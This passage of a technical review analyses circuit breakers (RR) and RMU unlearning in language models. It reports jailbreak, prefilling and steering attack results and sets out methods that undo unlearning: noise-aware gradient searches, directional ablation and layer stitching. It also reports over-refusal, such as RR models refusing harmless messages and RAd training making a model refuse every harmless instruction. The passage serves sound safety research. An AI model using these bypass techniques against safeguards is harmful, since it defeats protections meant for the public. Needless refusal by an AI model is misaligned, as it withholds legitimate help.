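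Adding the examples designed to bypass refusal lowered attack success from 5.8% to 2.5%, as the interruption account would predict. However, the original Llama-3-8B averaged about 43% on the closest matching tests, so RR provided most of the protection even without those examples. RR evidently doesn't depend on training on harmful replies in isolation.

Leaving refusals out of the retain set lowered attack success from 2.5% to 0.6% but weakened the model's general abilities. A plausible reason is that, without refusals to preserve, training no longer penalizes the model for corrupting its activations as soon as it reads a harmful request. If so, a trigger that fires on the request stops more attacks than one that fires only on the reply, and RR gives up some robustness to keep the model useful.

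The retain set also helps determine what the model treats as harmful. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) compared RR models trained with and without XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound alarming. Without it, Llama-3-8B complied with slightly fewer of these requests, but Mistral-7B's compliance dropped drastically because it had learned to respond with gibberish. At least in Mistral, then, RR learns part of the boundary around harmful states from its training examples instead of finding all of it already in the model.

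Zou and colleagues chose an orthogonality loss because they wanted the new activations to be as unhelpful as possible to the harmful process. They compared it with several losses that push activations towards random vectors. One used a new random vector with only positive entries at each training step. It worked on Llama-3-8B, but attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the orthogonality loss. The same loss failed to train at all with vectors centred on zero. This makes sense geometrically, because vectors with only positive entries point in a similar direction, so the model can move towards their average. In thousands of dimensions, a random vector centred on zero is nearly at right angles to any given activation, and such vectors average to zero, so successive training steps cancel out.

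Orthogonality mattered less on Mistral-7B, where attack success was 7.0% with RR's loss, 6.1% with random positive vectors and 2.8% with RMU's loss. RMU's loss damaged conversation more, scoring 7.1 against RR's 7.5 on MT-Bench, which grades replies out of ten. Harmful generation can therefore be broken by moving activations away from their original direction, but also by using RMU's fixed target. It would be hard to argue that RR interrupts a process while RMU does something fundamentally different, at least when both train on the same conversations.

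### The attack results of 2024

In their main test, Zou and colleagues gave each model HarmBench's harmful requests, both directly and through nine kinds of attack. They had chosen RR's settings using fixed attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set, but hadn't trained on any attack. They checked the HarmBench classifier's labels by hand. For comparison, they included a version of Mistral-7B adversarially trained to resist one kind of attack, gradient-optimised text added to the request. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for some of the tests.

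| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with RR | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, adversarial training | Mistral-7B with RR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 |
| Request refined by another model | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| Gradient-optimised text | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Prefilling | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
| Steered activations | 91.2 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 |
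| Average of all ten tests | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |

Circuit breakers reduced the models' abilities only slightly. MT-Bench scores fell from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama-3-8B and from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral-7B. The average score on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks fell by half a point for Llama and stayed the same for Mistral.

The adversarially trained model did better than RR on the attack it had trained against and much worse on most others. This fits the argument that training against one attack protects mainly against that attack, while training on harmful outputs protects more widely. But the two models also learned from different data, so the comparison isn't clean, and the results cover only attacks available in mid-2024. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, soon disputed the robustness claims.

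Four of the ten tests account for nearly four-fifths of the original Llama's average: gradient-optimised text, prefilling, steered activations and a related attack that optimises the input vectors directly. Ordinary refusal training already did fairly well against the other six. RR's large gain on Llama therefore comes mostly from attacks that force the model past its refusal, either by starting its reply or by tampering with its inputs or activations.

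### Why prefilling matters, and what it leaves open

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model continue. To use a harmless example, the supplied text might be "Sure, here's how bread rises". Refusal training is weak here because the reply is already past the point where the model would refuse, which is why the original Llama-3-8B complied 84.9% of the time. If RR only strengthened the tendency to begin with an apology, it should have failed in the same way. The attack succeeded only 3.3% of the time against the RR model, so something in that model can act after the reply has started.

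Two extensions of the method gave similar results. Zou and colleagues applied RR to Llama-3-8B, which could already use software tools, after adding examples of tool use to both datasets. They then tested it on 100 requests for harmful actions, and in half of the tests they forced the reply to begin with the name of the tool. The original model complied with 58% of requests when it was free to choose whether to call a tool and 82% when the call was forced. A prompt to behave safely lowered these rates to 29% and 78%, and RR lowered them to 8% and 14%. They also applied RR to a model that reads images as well as text. Images altered to elicit harmful answers succeeded 91.0% of the time against the original model, 96.2% with a safety prompt and 14.3% with RR.

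Prefilling clearly distinguishes RR from refusal training, but it distinguishes much less clearly between a model that interrupts its own harmful output and one that detects harmful requests. The harmful request is still in the prompt in plain words, and Kwon stresses that prefilling leaves its activations unchanged. In Kwon's experiments, a probe reading only the request flagged every attacked prompt, with no false alarms on ordinary harmless instructions. A model that corrupted its activations whenever it read such a request would also resist prefilling, even if it were insensitive to its own output.

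The supplied openings weaken the test further. Zou and colleagues used generic ones that agree to help and restate the request. These openings contain the request's key terms but none of the dangerous content, so a trigger that responds to words could fire on them as well as on the request. A test of interruption alone would need a harmful reply with no recognisably harmful request before it.

With RR, attacks on Mistral succeeded 4.9% of the time under prefilling but 23.3% of the time when another language model kept refining the request. The wording of the request shouldn't make so much difference if only the state behind the reply mattered, so the gap hints that the trigger relies partly on the request. However, a softened request may draw a softer reply that falls outside RR's training examples, which could also explain the gap.

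### Detection in the reply

A mechanism that interrupts harmful generation but leaves harmless generation alone has to respond differently to the two. It could do this without detecting harmful content only if the damage were confined to a part of the model that harmless text never uses, just as a car with no reverse gear needs no sensor to stop it from reversing.

RR's loss makes it unlikely that circuit breakers work without detecting harmful content. Suppose an activation on harmful text is (4, 3), where the first entry carries grammar and subject matter that harmless text also needs and the second is specific to harmful replies. Setting the second entry to zero gives (4, 0), whose cosine similarity with the original is 16/(5 × 4) = 0.8, so the loss is still high. Changing the activation to (−3, 4) brings the loss to zero but also overwrites the first entry. The retain term penalizes changes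 to that entry on harmless text, so the model has to change it only on harmful text, which requires a way to distinguish the two. The mechanism could be very simple, such as weights that turn the harmful component into a large vector, but it would still be detection, with the size of the component as the score.

RR's designers do not deny this either. Zou and colleagues define circuit breaking to include techniques that monitor harmful representations as well as techniques that change them. Dan H, who worked on both RMU and circuit breakers, described circuit breaking in an online discussion of the method as "grab concept and put an internal tripwire around it". He thought a detection-based method might perform about as well.

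Zou and colleagues then trained probes on RR's own datasets to classify the activations of each token in a reply. If any token's score crossed a threshold, their system replaced the whole reply with a refusal. They set the threshold so that the system refused about as many harmless conversations as RR did. The following figures are attack success rates in percent, averaged over a plain request and four attacks.

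| | Original | Linear probe | Small neural network as probe | RR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.6 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.6 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 11.2 |

An explicit detector that monitors the reply thus gives most of the protection that RR does. On Mistral, the neural-network probe beat RR on two of the five tests. RR was still better on average, and the comparison favoured the probes because the attacks targeted only the language model. RR's advantage may come from having far more weights to train than a probe does, or from acting at several layers, so it doesn't necessarily mean that RR works without detecting harmful content.

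The interruption account moves detection from the request to the reply. Detection can then happen once the model has produced something recognisably harmful, so it doesn't depend on identifying every disguised request.

RR seems to respond both to harmful content in the prompt and to harmful text the model is writing. Zou and colleagues gave the RR version of Mistral a harmful opening and found that its activations changed while it was still reading the supplied text. When they obscured the dangerous word, the activations changed only after the model had begun to write. This is direct evidence that RR can take effect mid-reply, although it comes from a single example. However, the discussion under *breaking circuit breakers*, a short online investigation of the method, includes examples of the RR model refusing harmless messages that only mentioned drugs or crime.

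### Whether harmful output has a common internal form

A token's activations depend on every token before it, including the attack, so the claim that harmful output has the same representation whatever prompted it can't be strictly true. The argument only requires that some part of the activations stay recognisable across attacks and that RR's trigger depend on that part.

The best evidence for a shared process comes from removing weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) scored each weight by how much it contributed to harmful replies, excluded those that mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the highest-scoring ones to zero. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) sharply reduced harmful replies under eight kinds of jailbreak. The models kept most of their general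 abilities, but they followed instructions less well and refused too often.

Deleting weights chosen from one category of harm also reduced other categories. For example, deleting those found with malware requests reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The edited models usually refused even after a harmful opening. When Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal as well, the models often wrote incoherent text. This closely resembles the effect of a circuit breaker, but nothing triggers it, because the weights are gone for every input. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger, and a little fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored their ability to comply. A model can apparently lose the ability to generate harmful content while keeping much of the knowledge behind it.

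This supports the idea that RR has a common process to act on, but it doesn't show that RR acts on it. Orgad and colleagues say that the weights they found are necessary but not sufficient for harmful replies, and different attacks could send different activations through the same weights. They also found that the separation grows with safety training. A version of Mistral-7B without explicit safety training showed no separation after they disabled refusal. RR worked on a similar Mistral model, so it may not need a separable process.

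Studies suggest that harmful requests vary more than harmful outputs. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and trained probes on the last token of each prompt to predict which would succeed. The probes were 70% to 80% accurate or better on familiar attacks, but often did worse than guessing on attacks left out of training. A detector trained on known attacks may therefore miss new ones, which is a good reason to look for harm in outputs.

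*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that steering activations with a vector derived from one type of jailbreak could stop other types from working. It also found that, in most of the models tested, effective jailbreaks weakened the model's representation of the request as harmful. Since the reply's activations draw on those of the request, such an attack may weaken the representation of harmfulness in the reply too. Circuit breakers' success against prefilling can't rule this out, because prefilling leaves the request unchanged.

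The most direct test of RR's premise is whether training on one kind of harm protects against others. Zou and colleagues divided their training data into six categories, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six. If harmful replies shared one recognisable state, training on any category should have protected against the rest. On Llama-3-8B, protection was strong within the training category, but protection in other categories depended on how similar they were to it. Training on a broad category of harmful and illegal activities transferred better than training on cybercrime. Mistral-7B was less sensitive to the choice of training category.

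So RR, at least on Llama, learns something more specific than harmfulness in general, and the "well defined set" of outputs has to include examples close to what defenders want to block. It may also have to include different contexts, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the RR model represents the same harmful reply as more benign when a conversation leads up to it gradually.

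## How corruption spreads and turns output into gibberish

Łucki and colleagues traced the corruption through one prompt, a multiple-choice question about what might happen if a virulence factor (a trait that helps a microbe cause disease) passed from one microbe to another. Zephyr-7B splits "virulence" into several tokens, starting with "vir". They ran the prompt through the original model and the RMU version, then computed the cosine similarity between every pair of the prompt's tokens at layers 7, 20 and 31.

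At layer 7, where RMU's loss applies, the prompt's activations fall into two groups. Those from "vir" onwards are nearly alike, with similarities above 0.8. Those before "vir" are only moderately similar to one another and very different from the later ones. The original model's activations don't split this way. A few tokens near the end differ from the rest, but they mark the structure of the chat and have unusual activations in the original model too.

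Adding one long vector to many different activations would produce this pattern. For example, the activations (1, 2) and (2, −1) of two tokens are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. Adding (6, 8) to both gives (7, 10) and (8, 7), whose similarity is 0.97. The difference between the two vectors is still (−1, 3), so the tokens' own content remains, but the shared vector is much larger. As a rough guide to scale, if the tokens' own vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other and to the shared vector, a similarity of 0.8 means that the shared vector is twice as long as each token's own vector.

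This is one prompt, so it can't show how regular the pattern is. In a larger comparison, Łucki and colleagues plotted the RMU model's activations on WMDP questions and on Wikipedia text along their two main directions of variation. A straight line separated the two groups almost perfectly. But they left out the first 40 tokens of each question to make sure the noise was already present, so the plot can't show where the noise starts.

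### How later tokens pick up the noise

The tokens before "vir" stay uncorrupted because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes. That doesn't explain why nearly everything after "vir" changes, including harmless words such as "from" and "to".

RMU's training loss favours corruption that starts at the first clear sign of hazardous text and continues from there. In a virology paper, the loss pushes the activations on "the" toward the same target as those on "virus", but in a Wikipedia article from the retain set, it penalises any change to the activations on "the". Only the preceding text distinguishes the two cases, and there is little or none of it at the start of a document.

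Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between tokens, and it could spread the corruption in two ways. RMU's trained MLPs in layers 5 and 6 may add noise at "vir", and attention in layers 6 and 7 could then copy some of that noise to later tokens. Alternatively, attention in the untouched early layers may have already given the later tokens ordinary information about the subject, and the trained MLPs could respond by producing fresh noise at each token. Łucki and colleagues conclude that "vir" introduced the noise, but they didn't test how it spread. Blocking attention to "vir" in layers 6 and 7 alone would help distinguish these explanations, because it would stop the copying and leave most of the information about the subject in place.

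The residual stream is a running sum (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026), so noise from layer 7 remains in every later layer unless some component adds its negative. RMU doesn't change the layers above 7, so they aren't trained to cancel the noise.

Those layers also rescale each vector to a standard length before they process it, which makes the noise more harmful. In the example above, the two original vectors are 1.41 apart after rescaling to length 1. With the noise added, they are 0.24 apart. The later layers receive about a sixth of the usual difference between the tokens, mixed with a large component unlike anything they received in training.

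By the later layers, the similarity between tokens has settled at around 0.3, but the model's accuracy doesn't recover. Łucki and colleagues converted the activations after each layer directly into scores for the letters A to D. On WMDP biology questions, accuracy was 66.2% at the original model's best layer and 31.8% at the RMU model's best layer.

### Supplying part of a correct answer

Łucki and colleagues also tried a demanding version of prefilling on the RMU model. They supplied the start of a correct answer, varying its length, and the model still continued in gibberish. They don't say how many prompts they tried, so this is an informal observation, but it fits the "vir" pattern. The supplied words come after the trigger, so the noise affects them too.

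In a related measurement, the original Zephyr wrote 50 tokens after each WMDP biology question. The RMU model's perplexity on this text was about 2,370, roughly 1,600 times the original's. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives to each token, so lower is better. The original gave a typical token a probability of about two in three, while the RMU model gave it about one in 2,400, even with all the preceding words of the answer as context.

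A model that had only forgotten virology could still continue an English sentence, so RMU must be adding something that disrupts language itself, although it could also have destroyed some knowledge. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* supports this reading, since removing the noise from the residual stream mostly restored coherence. Some replies break down gradually, partway through the answer.

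### Why a random target ruins the next prediction

Dang and colleagues explain the gibberish by following a corrupted activation to the end of the network. Let g stand for all the layers above RMU's chosen layer, and W for the final matrix, which turns a token's vector into a logit (a raw score) for each possible next token. They assume that a well-trained RMU model moves every token of a forget text to c·u + ε, where ε is a small random error with variance η in every direction. If J is the Jacobian of g at c·u, then

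$$\text{logits} \approx W g(c\,u) + W J^{\top} \varepsilon \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\bigl(W g(c\,u),\; \eta\, W J^{\top} J W^{\top}\bigr)$$

The term W g(c·u) is the same for every hazardous prompt because c and u are fixed. Only ε varies with the question, and the analysis treats ε as noise. The logits therefore contain no usable information about the question, so the model's choice between A, B, C and D should be right about a quarter of the time.

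Dang and colleagues also argue that random logits mean low confidence. This is less convincing, because widely scattered random logits can produce an arbitrary but very confident prediction. If three tokens have equal logits, each gets a probability of one third, but if their logits are 5, 1 and −2, the first gets 98%.

The evidence comes from the highest logit for each of 30 tokens generated after each of 3,260 WMDP questions. These values were lower and less spread out in the RMU model than in the original. The highest logit measures confidence only indirectly, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. For example, adding 10 to every logit would raise the highest one but leave every probability unchanged.

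The "vir" prompt also departs from the assumption in the analysis. Its early tokens keep their normal activations, and the layers above 7 can still use them, so the prediction can still depend partly on the prompt. The analysis describes an extreme case that real RMU models approach after the trigger.

### How long the target must be

The constant c sets the target's length. In Dang and colleagues' experiments on Zephyr, a larger c brought the activations closer to the direction of u and lowered WMDP accuracy further, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy.

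The right value of c depends on the layer. When RMU was tested at each layer from 3 to 31 with c fixed at 6.5, it worked at layers 3 to 10 but not at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, activations on forget text started out shorter than 6.5, and training stretched them towards the target. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5, training left their length unchanged, and the loss failed to converge.

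A likely reason is that the trained layers can only add to the residual stream. They can lengthen activations by adding the same vector to every hazardous token, but to shorten them, they have to cancel what earlier layers wrote, which differs from token to token. If so, RMU works only when it can add a vector large enough to outweigh the original activations.

Dang and colleagues also found that deeper layers are less sensitive to noise. They added a fixed noise vector ξ to the average activation h on forget text and measured the relative change in a later layer's output:

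$$\frac{\lVert g(h + \xi) - g(h) \rVert^2}{\lVert g(h) \rVert^2}$$

In the original versions of Zephyr, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, this ratio fell with depth, so the same noise does less damage there.

Their remedy, adaptive RMU, makes the target proportional to the length of the original activation. The forget term becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}} \, \bigl\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x) - \beta\,\lVert h_{\text{old}}(x) \rVert\, u \bigr\rVert^2$$

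with β usually set to 5. An activation of length 4 then has a target of length 20, and one of length 30 has a target of length 150. At layer 7 of Zephyr, this lowered biology accuracy from ordinary RMU's 28.8% to 23.7%, while MMLU fell from 56.8% to 55.0%. The gain was larger at layers 11 to 31, where biology accuracy was on average 15.6 points lower than with ordinary RMU.

Length isn't the only factor, though. Llama-3-8B scored 71.2% in biology before training. Adaptive RMU lowered that to 29.3% at layer 7 and 35.5% at layer 17, but only to 65.1% at layer 10, and it had almost no effect at the last layer.

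### Why gradient-based tests can mislead

RMU's designers reported that an automated search for jailbreak text failed against their model. Such a search uses gradients to estimate how much a small change to each token would help. Dang and colleagues show why RMU interferes with this. If the activations at layer 7 are close to c·u whatever the prompt contains, changing a token has almost no effect on anything above that layer. The gradient is then close to zero, too small to show which changes would help. Dang and colleagues count this as a strength of RMU.

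The test is poor at showing what the model has lost, because a gradient near zero is just as compatible with intact knowledge behind the noise as with erased knowledge. The step-like pattern makes this worse. A step function is flat on both sides of the step, so its slope doesn't show that a change of wording might cross the step and turn the noise off. Łucki and colleagues warn that noise-based unlearning can produce misleadingly good results in these tests.

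They also point out that, given the prefilling result, the standard search can't help much. It looks for text that makes the model begin its reply in a particular way, but the model returns to gibberish even when someone supplies the beginning.

The search succeeded once its objective took account of the noise. With the resulting text placed before the questions, the RMU model's accuracy in biology rose from 29.9% to 53.9%, compared with 64.4% for the original Zephyr. The model's weights hadn't changed, so the knowledge behind those extra correct answers must have been there all along, and the earlier failed search was poor evidence that RMU had erased it.

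Fluency also didn't reliably indicate accuracy. Łucki and colleagues compared 24 such texts and found that those that restored the most accuracy didn't always restore readable output. With others, the model conversed normally but gave confident wrong answers.

### Replacing the random vector with a meaningful one

The concept-vector experiments in *Beyond Forgetting* give an idea of how strongly the target shapes the model's behaviour. For truthfulness, the paper trains a linear probe on layer 7 activations to separate true answers from false ones, then uses the probe's weights, scaled to length 1, as the direction v.

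The experiments use v in two ways. The first is ordinary RMU with c·v as the target instead of c·u. The second, representational addition (RAd), adds c·v to the original activation, so the target is h_old(x) + c·v. The table gives Zephyr-7B's scores in percent. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. One of its two multiple-choice versions has one correct answer per question, and the other can have several.

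| | TruthfulQA, one answer | TruthfulQA, several answers | WMDP | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 39.0 | 55.0 | 54.4 | 58.4 |
| RMU, random vector | 37.4 | 55.1 | 26.5 | 55.3 |
| RMU, truthfulness vector | 39.5 | 56.1 | 24.9 | 53.8 |
| RAd, random vector | 38.4 | 55.9 | 25.6 | 55.9 |
| RAd, truthfulness vector | 44.9 | 62.3 | 28.2 | 54.9 |

With RAd, the truthfulness vector raised the two TruthfulQA scores by 5.9 and 7.3 points, while a random vector barely changed them. With RMU, the gains were only 0.5 and 1.1 points, so the effect is much weaker for the method people actually use. Vectors for other concepts had larger effects. One for the task of naming a country's capital raised RAd Zephyr's accuracy from 24.6% to 69.0% on prompts that gave a country but didn't specify the task.

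These results bear on the idea that RMU is a form of conditional steering. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and conditional steering adds it only in certain contexts. With the switch s(x) from the detector account, which is 1 on hazardous text and 0 on harmless text, RAd's ideal solution is

$$h_{\text{new}}(x) = h_{\text{old}}(x) + s(x)\,c\,v$$

*Beyond Forgetting* gives some evidence for such a switch. Steering the untrained model with the same vector on every prompt made it more truthful but either left WMDP and MMLU scores unchanged or lowered both. Training with RAd lowered WMDP by 26 points and MMLU by only 3.5, so the trained model treats the two kinds of text differently.

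But if the corruption switched on only for harmful content, the TruthfulQA scores wouldn't have changed, because those questions have little to do with pathogens or hacking. The refusal results are even stronger evidence against this. After RAd training with a refusal vector, Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmless instructions rose from 3.8% to 100%, compared with 4.8% after training with a random vector. Its MMLU score fell by only 1.3 points. The refusal vector evidently affects prompts far from the forget set.

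The retain set may be responsible. It consists of Wikipedia articles, so the loss doesn't keep s(x) at zero on user instructions. Even a small value may be enough to make a safety-trained model refuse. In ordinary RMU, s(x) may also be above zero on these instructions, but a slight shift in a meaningless direction would hardly affect benchmark scores. "Conditional steering" is still a reasonable description if the condition is a matter of degree.

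A random direction is almost certain to be meaningless in this sense. *Beyond Forgetting* proves that if u is equally likely to point in any direction in d dimensions, its cosine similarity with a given concept vector lies between −δ and δ with a probability of at least

$$1 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-1)\,\delta^2}{2}\right)$$

For 4,096 dimensions and δ = 0.1, the chance of falling outside that range is less than three in a billion. RMU's own vectors don't quite meet the condition, because all their entries are positive and any two of the vectors have a similarity of about 0.75. Even so, the measured similarities between random vectors and the vectors for truthfulness, sentiment and refusal were close to zero.

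How garbled the output is also depends on the target. A language model judge often rated RAd models' responses to WMDP questions as more grammatical when the target was a concept vector. A model can therefore score near chance on hazardous questions without writing nonsense. On MMLU questions, however, concept vectors made the text worse.

### RR has no common destination

RMU and RAd both depend on a direction that stays fixed throughout training. When *Beyond Forgetting* drew a new random vector at every step of RAd, WMDP accuracy stayed at 53.1% instead of falling to 26.5%, and the activations still had a similarity of 0.98 to the original ones. RR doesn't need a fixed direction because it compares each activation only with the original version of that activation.

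If two activations on hazardous text are (3, 4) and (4, 3), RMU with a target of (6, 8) trains the model to move both to that point. RR could instead turn each by 90 degrees, giving (−4, 3) and (−3, 4). Both would then have zero loss but be as far apart as before. A perfectly trained RMU model would therefore lose all the information at that layer that distinguishes hazardous prompts from each other. A perfectly trained RR model could keep that information in a form that later layers can't use. But RR's loss also allows all hazardous activations to point in the same direction, so only measurements on trained models can show which outcome RR produces.

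Dang and colleagues' analysis therefore doesn't carry over to RR. Their explanations of the arbitrary predictions and the vanishing gradients both rely on a target that is the same for every prompt. Łucki and colleagues found the start of the noise by looking for a run of tokens whose activations suddenly resemble one another, but this sign might not appear in an RR model either. To find where its corruption begins, researchers would have to compare each token's activation with the same token's activation in the original model.

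## Whether the knowledge survives once corruption is cancelled

On the removal account, cancelling the corruption would make the model write fluent English again, but it still couldn't answer the questions correctly. Training could remove the knowledge even if the loss doesn't reward forgetting. If the neuron hypothesis is right, a neuron that now writes noise on virology papers can no longer write what it used to write there.

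Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact meaning. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after the model's original training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the correct answer had been 1949 instead of 1948, unlearning would have produced the same weights, apart from the randomness of training.

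Nobody can directly check whether the knowledge survives. The ideal test would compare the model with one trained from scratch without the dangerous text, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls this computationally infeasible for modern language models. A low WMDP score doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, since ECO achieved one without changing any weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports the same result from redirecting Zephyr's activations while it ran, which lowered the model's cybersecurity accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5% and its MMLU score by less than a point.

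Researchers therefore try to cancel the corruption and check whether the model then answers correctly. Correct answers show that the knowledge survived, provided the test didn't supply them, but wrong answers don't show that it was lost, because the attempt to cancel the corruption may have failed.

### Directional ablation

If RMU adds a long vector in one direction, the obvious remedy is to delete everything that lies along that direction. Directional ablation does this. For an activation h and a direction r of length 1,

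$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\, r$$

The product h·r measures how far h extends along r, and the formula subtracts exactly that much.

In the earlier two-entry example, a token's original activation is (1, 2) and RMU adds (6, 8), giving (7, 10). The noise direction is r = (0.6, 0.8). For the corrupted activation, h·r is 7 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 12.2, and subtracting 12.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (7.32, 9.76) leaves (−0.32, 0.24). For the original activation, h·r is 2.2, and subtracting 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76) also leaves (−0.32, 0.24).

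So ablation removes the noise completely, but it also removes the original activation's component of 2.2 along r. If later layers depended on that component, the model will still get some answers wrong, even if RMU erased no knowledge. Deleting one direction usually does much less damage in 4,096 dimensions than in two, but how much depends on what the model used that direction for.

An inaccurate estimate of r also leaves noise behind. The noise in the example has length 10. If the estimated direction is off by 10 degrees, ablation leaves noise of length 10 × sin 10° ≈ 1.7, not much less than the length of the original activation (2.2). For both reasons, incomplete recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed.

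Successful recovery is much more informative than failed recovery, because deleting a component can't add facts about viruses. It also shows that RMU doesn't fully reach its target. If training had moved the activation to the target of (6, 8), ablation would leave (0, 0), and the later layers would get no information from it.

### From partial to full recovery in Zephyr

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* reports the first test of this kind. Arditi and Chughtai averaged the last-token activations of the original Zephyr and the RMU model over a set of hazardous prompts, and used the difference between the two averages as the noise direction. They did this separately for biology and cybersecurity, then removed both directions throughout the RMU model.

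The model became mostly coherent again, and its activations moved back towards the original's. When asked about Thumb mode, it now correctly replied that this is "a compressed instruction encoding used in ARM-based microcontrollers". But when asked about drug resistance in influenza, it answered fluently that there was no known mutation of the kind asked about, although the original model had named one. The removal account predicts this kind of answer, which is fluent but lacks the knowledge.

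On WMDP, ablation recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. Arditi and Chughtai concluded that RMU has a shallow effect, which floods the residual stream with noise, and a deeper one, which keeps knowledge inaccessible even after the noise is gone. They attributed the deeper effect to the repurposed neurons.

Łucki and colleagues then estimated a separate direction at each layer instead of using one direction throughout. This raised the RMU model's biology accuracy from 29.9% to 64.7%, about the same as the original Zephyr's 64.4%. Arditi and Chughtai's method had reached 54.2%. Cybersecurity accuracy rose from 27.7% to 41.6%, recovering about 93% of the loss from the original 42.6%. MMLU scores hardly changed.

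This removes most of the evidence for a deeper level. Much of what looked like lost knowledge was noise that the first method had failed to clear, or useful signal that it had deleted. The model may still have lost a little knowledge. With 1,273 questions, the margin of error on an accuracy near 64% is about 2.6 points, and the total could also stay the same if the model got some questions newly wrong and others newly right.

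Ablation at layers 5, 6 and 7, which RMU had trained, was enough for full recovery. Ablation at layer 7 alone reached 56.7%, presumably because noise from layers 5 and 6 had already disturbed what the next layers computed.

The test doesn't produce full recovery for every method. Łucki and colleagues applied the same tests to two other versions of Zephyr. They trained one with negative preference optimization (NPO), which makes correct hazardous answers less likely, and the other with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of safety training, to prefer refusals on hazardous topics. The table shows biology accuracy in percent.

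| | RMU | NPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any recovery attempt | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Directional ablation | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuning on ten harmless examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Deleting the weights tied to the loss | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Answers read from the best single layer | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |

RMU was the easiest of the three methods to reverse in every test that intervened in the model. NPO was the most resistant, but it reduced general ability more than RMU did, with MMLU at 52.1% compared with 57.1%. Some of NPO's resistance may come from this general damage to the model.

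### Recovery without the original model

Most of these directions came from comparing the RMU model with the original, so some of the recovered knowledge might come from the original model. A fixed direction can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, but the cleanest tests don't use the original model at all.

Łucki and colleagues found directions by comparing the RMU model's own activations on hazardous questions with its activations on harmless text. Ablating them brought biology accuracy to 52.5% when the harmless text was Wikipedia and 54.6% when it was MMLU questions. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, did the same with a single direction at a single layer. Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 48.9%, recovering about half of what RMU had removed. Ablating a random direction left it at 31.2%, and MMLU accuracy didn't fall. Everything recovered this way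 must have been in the RMU model already. The same edit gained only two points in cybersecurity, so the evidence that knowledge survives there depends more on comparisons with the original model.

Sharma and Trivedi also tested a more drastic intervention, called stitching. They ran a question through the original Zephyr, copied its activations after a chosen layer into the RMU model, and ran the remaining layers there. Copying after layer 5 restored biology accuracy to 63.2%, although layers 6 and 7 still had RMU's weights.

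A control experiment weakens the evidence from stitching that the knowledge survived. Sharma and Trivedi gave the original model the same question with its four options in a different order. The stitched model then chose the letter that was correct in the original model's version 60.6% of the time, and the letter that was correct in its own version only 12.6% of the time. They conclude that the copied activations carry the answer. The activations might instead carry only the question and the order of the options, and later layers might work out the answer. In either case, a successful stitch shows little about what RMU did to the layers it bypasses.

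Putting RMU's version of layer 5, 6 or 7 alone into the original Zephyr left biology accuracy unchanged at 64% to 66%. Accuracy fell to 30% only when all three were replaced. Restoring just one original layer in the RMU model raised accuracy to 63% for layer 5, 62% for layer 6 and 47% for layer 7.

These figures count against the neuron hypothesis. If RMU had overwritten neurons that the model needed for biology, at least one of the layers it changed should do some damage on its own in an otherwise normal model, and none did. With layer 5 restored, the overwritten weights in layers 6 and 7 together lowered the score by about two points. Łucki and colleagues achieved full recovery by deleting only the noise, with all three changed layers still in place, which counts against the possibility that the model loses redundantly stored facts only when all three layers change. RMU therefore probably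 removed little, if any, of the biology knowledge that WMDP measures.

Sharma and Trivedi compared RMU with two other unlearned versions of Zephyr. Like RMU, ELM edits a few early layers, and removing a direction found in the ELM model alone raised its biology accuracy from 24.1% to 39.4%. SimNPO updates the whole network, and its effect was spread over eight to ten layers. Restoring any one of them recovered less than it did for RMU. How much a test recovers therefore depends partly on how widely a method spreads its changes, not just on how much knowledge it leaves.

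### Why the answers are missing from the activations

One result still seems to suggest that the knowledge was removed. Łucki and colleagues used the logit lens, which reads answers directly from each layer's activations, and found no layer in the RMU model that did much better than chance. Li and colleagues' probes had also failed to find the answers.

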